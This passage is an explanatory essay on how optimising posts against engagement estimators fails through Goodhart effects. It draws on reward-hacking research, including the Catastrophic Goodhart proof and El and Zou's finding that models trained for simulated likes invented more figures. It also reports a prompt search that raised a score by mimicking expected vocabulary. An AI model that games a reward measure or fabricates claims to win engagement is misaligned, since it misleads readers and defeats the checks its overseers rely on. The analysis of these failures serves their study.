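A common safeguard is to penalise drift from the original model, as Jiang and colleagues did with AdLlama. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail completely. If the estimator's errors have a heavy tail and true quality does not, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no drift, while its texts are no better than the original model's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

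Suppose the original model writes a certain bizarre post once in a million attempts. The estimator wrongly gives it a score of 10,000 and scores other posts near zero. If training makes the model write the bizarre post once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.006, compared with about 2 for picking the best of 20 texts, so the penalty is tiny. The other 99.9% of posts are the same as before.

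The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if neither the errors nor true quality has a heavy tail, the two are independent, and quality has no upper bound. They tested two reward models for language and found mostly light tails. They suspect that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because the errors were not independent of quality, so the most overrated answers tended to be bad.

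Estimators of cascade size may be more vulnerable, because the expected size grows steeply as the reproduction number, R, approaches 1. If the true R is 0.8, the expected size is 5, but an estimate of 0.99 gives a prediction of 100. Ordinary errors in R can therefore produce a heavy tail of errors in size. Predicting the logarithm of the size reduces this problem, but it can put posts in the wrong order when the goal is to rank them by average reposts.

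Capping the score also removes the tail, but real repost counts have a heavy tail too. With a cap of 100, a post that would get 10,000 reposts scores the same as one that would get 100.

A drift penalty can work less well than hoped even without heavy tails. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 33% after 45, although measured drift was still below 0.01.

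### Which mistakes produce which posts

An estimator that overrates arousal will favour alarming or angry rewrites. For example, "The council wants to close the branch on Sundays" might become "The council is robbing our children of their Sundays". Dong and colleagues trained a language model on the most liked comments on Brazilian climate videos. Its comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on random comments. A version called "Extreme" added more detail and more intense rhetoric. The scores were based on similarity to existing comments, so they don't show that real viewers would have liked the new ones more.

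If an estimator attributes the effect of an author's fame to good wording, a program that uses it to rewrite posts will imitate the wording of famous authors. It could add "sources say", a phrase newspapers use, to the post of a librarian who has no sources. This would bring no extra reposts and make the post false.

Overestimating how likely well-connected followers are to repost can lead to text that appeals less to everyone else. Suppose ordinary followers produce three reposts on average, and a journalist's repost would bring 1,000 more. The journalist's true chance of reposting is 0.1%, but the estimator puts it at 1%. A rewrite full of media gossip doubles both the true and estimated chances and halves the reposts from ordinary followers. The predicted number of reposts rises from 13 to 21.5, while the true expected number falls from 4 to 3.5.

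Finally, most estimators don't account for followers who mute or unfollow an account. Suppose an alarmist style gets the librarian 10% more reposts per follower, but 1% of the remaining followers mute or unfollow after each post. If no new followers arrive, the advantage disappears after ten posts. Over 50 posts, the librarian gets 13% fewer reposts in total than with the plain style. An estimator that predicts only the next post's reposts will score the alarmist style higher every time.

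### Training on simulated likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a language model to please a simulated audience affects its truthfulness. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write posts about news articles, and instructed them to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with short biographies, including fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each of 1,024 articles, the model being trained wrote competing posts, and each reader chose one to like. One training method had the model imitate the posts that most readers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

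El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new articles. GPT-4o checked each post for what they call "disinformation", meaning figures that were not in the source. They repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

| Readers described by | Model and training | Win rate above 50% | Posts with unsupported figures |
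|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Qwen, imitation | +5.4 points | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Biography | Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Biography | Llama, imitation | +2.8 points | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Biography | Llama, text feedback | +2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Demographics | Qwen, imitation | +2.4 points | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | +5.7 points | 2.70% → 4.79% |
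| Demographics | Llama, imitation | +5.1 points | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | +5.8 points | 5.86% → 5.66% |

The paper's abstract highlights the second row, where disinformation rose by 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post said 80.

All eight trained models beat the originals, but unsupported figures became more common in three cases and less common in five. The experiment therefore shows that training for likes can increase fabrication, but not that it generally does. In the study's other tasks, by contrast, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language increased in all eight combinations, although some increases were very small.

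The smaller changes may be partly due to chance. The original Qwen had no information about who would judge its posts, yet its rate of unsupported figures was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other. For Llama, the two rates differed by almost two points, nearly as much as the largest fall after training. Qwen's rise to 4.79% is too large to explain easily by chance.

The check for disinformation was also narrow. It would flag a true figure that the model had memorized from elsewhere, and miss a false claim without numbers. It agreed with human judgements on 18 of 20 posts, but 20 posts are too few to measure its accuracy when disinformation is this rare.

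El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the simulated result. Nobody tested whether real readers would also prefer its social media posts.

### Wrong estimator or wrong target

The Qwen results may reflect an estimator error, in which GPT-4o-mini's simulated readers prefer posts with invented figures but real readers don't, or real readers may share that preference. The simulated readers saw only the two posts, not the article, so they couldn't easily spot an invented figure. Many people scrolling through a feed can't either, though El and Zou note that some would recognise the fabrication and might penalise it.

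The explanation matters because the solutions differ. Better data on real reactions should help if the estimator is wrong, but if it is right, a more accurate estimator will find the most effective falsehoods more reliably.

Suppose the librarian randomly publishes either the true "The branch may close on Sundays" or the false "The branch is closing for good", and the estimator predicts twice as many reposts for the false version. If the false version gets no more reposts than the true one, the estimator is wrong. If it gets twice as many, the estimator's prediction is correct, and the problem is using reposts as the target.

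### Learning from optimised posts

Once authors use an estimator, the phrases it scores highly appear in the posts that train the next version. Real reactions to those posts could correct its mistakes. If thousands of small accounts start writing "sources say" and still get one repost each, a retrained estimator should give the phrase less weight.

The loop can also strengthen a mistake. If large accounts adopt the tool first, the recommended style will appear mostly in posts that would have spread anyway. If every author adopts it, no plain posts will be left for comparison. And if the style drives away followers who dislike it, those who stay will make it look more popular than it is.

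Training on simulated reactions doesn't correct mistakes about real people. The predictor that Zhang and colleagues trained on machine-written answers had a rank correlation of 0.95 on other machine-written answers, but −0.07 on real ones. Such an estimator would look almost perfect if it were tested only on text like its training data.

Fresh human feedback helps, but with diminishing returns, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add a gain proportional to log *k*. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from ten to twenty. They also expect retraining won't remove errors caused by noise or by features that correlate with quality but don't cause it.

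Optimisation can also reduce variety. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that reinforcing only successful outputs makes a model concentrate on a few kinds of text, while penalising failures preserves more variety. El and Zou's imitation method also learns only from successful outputs.

Less variety among the rewrites makes later searches less useful. If the true effects of the librarian's 20 rewrites had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the estimator's errors stayed the same, the winner's true gain would fall from 9% to about 2%. The librarian would hardly notice from the scores, because the predicted gain would fall only from 52% to 47%.

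### Remedies and their limits

The author can check the winning rewrite with a second estimator. If its errors are independent of the first one's, its estimate will average 0.08, the true gain. But two estimators trained on similar posts will share many errors. If half of the error variance is shared, the second estimate will average 0.25, or 28% more reposts, and much of the false gain will seem real. The check also loses its value if the author keeps generating rewrites until one passes.

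*A penalty for uncertainty* favours texts whose scores are more reliable. One method is to train several estimators and lower a text's score when they disagree. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites evidence that such methods reduce overoptimisation. These methods can't catch a mistake that all the estimators share. If all the estimators learned from the same newspapers that "sources say" gets reposts, they will agree about the phrase and the penalty won't correct the error.

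*Limiting the search* means trying fewer rewrites or stopping the training early. Aouad and colleagues studied how the best limit depends on the amount of data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. Their theory implies that the number of rewrites worth trying grows roughly in proportion to M, so this improvement takes about 500 times as much data and 500 times as many rewrites. The formula doesn't give the point where true quality peaks for a particular estimator, and finding it still requires some measure of true quality. If quality falls from the start, it is best not to search.

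*Randomised live tests* measure what readers do, so they can show when an estimator is wrong. They need far more readers than the librarian has, and a short test will miss followers who leave later. The winner of a live test is also subject to the optimiser's curse, because its measured result includes luck. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections in *Valuing Winners* and found that none was best in every situation. A simple option is to test the winner again on new readers. A live test will still select a false post if it really does get more reposts.

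*Adding accuracy or reader benefit to the target* is the only one of these remedies that deals with that problem. The program could reject any rewrite that adds a claim to the original post, or reward posts that readers later say were useful. Rejecting rewrites outright is safer than subtracting points for falsehoods, because a large enough predicted audience could outweigh the penalty.

But the new measure is an estimator too, and search can exploit its errors. A model that loses points for unsupported figures could write "a horrifying number of deaths" instead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automated search for better prompts in which a "rationale alignment" score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt raised the score by mimicking the expected vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful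 behaviour during training, but warn that no set of individual checks will catch everything. Reader benefit is even harder to measure because it requires asking people, and someone still has to decide how many reposts to give up for a more useful post.
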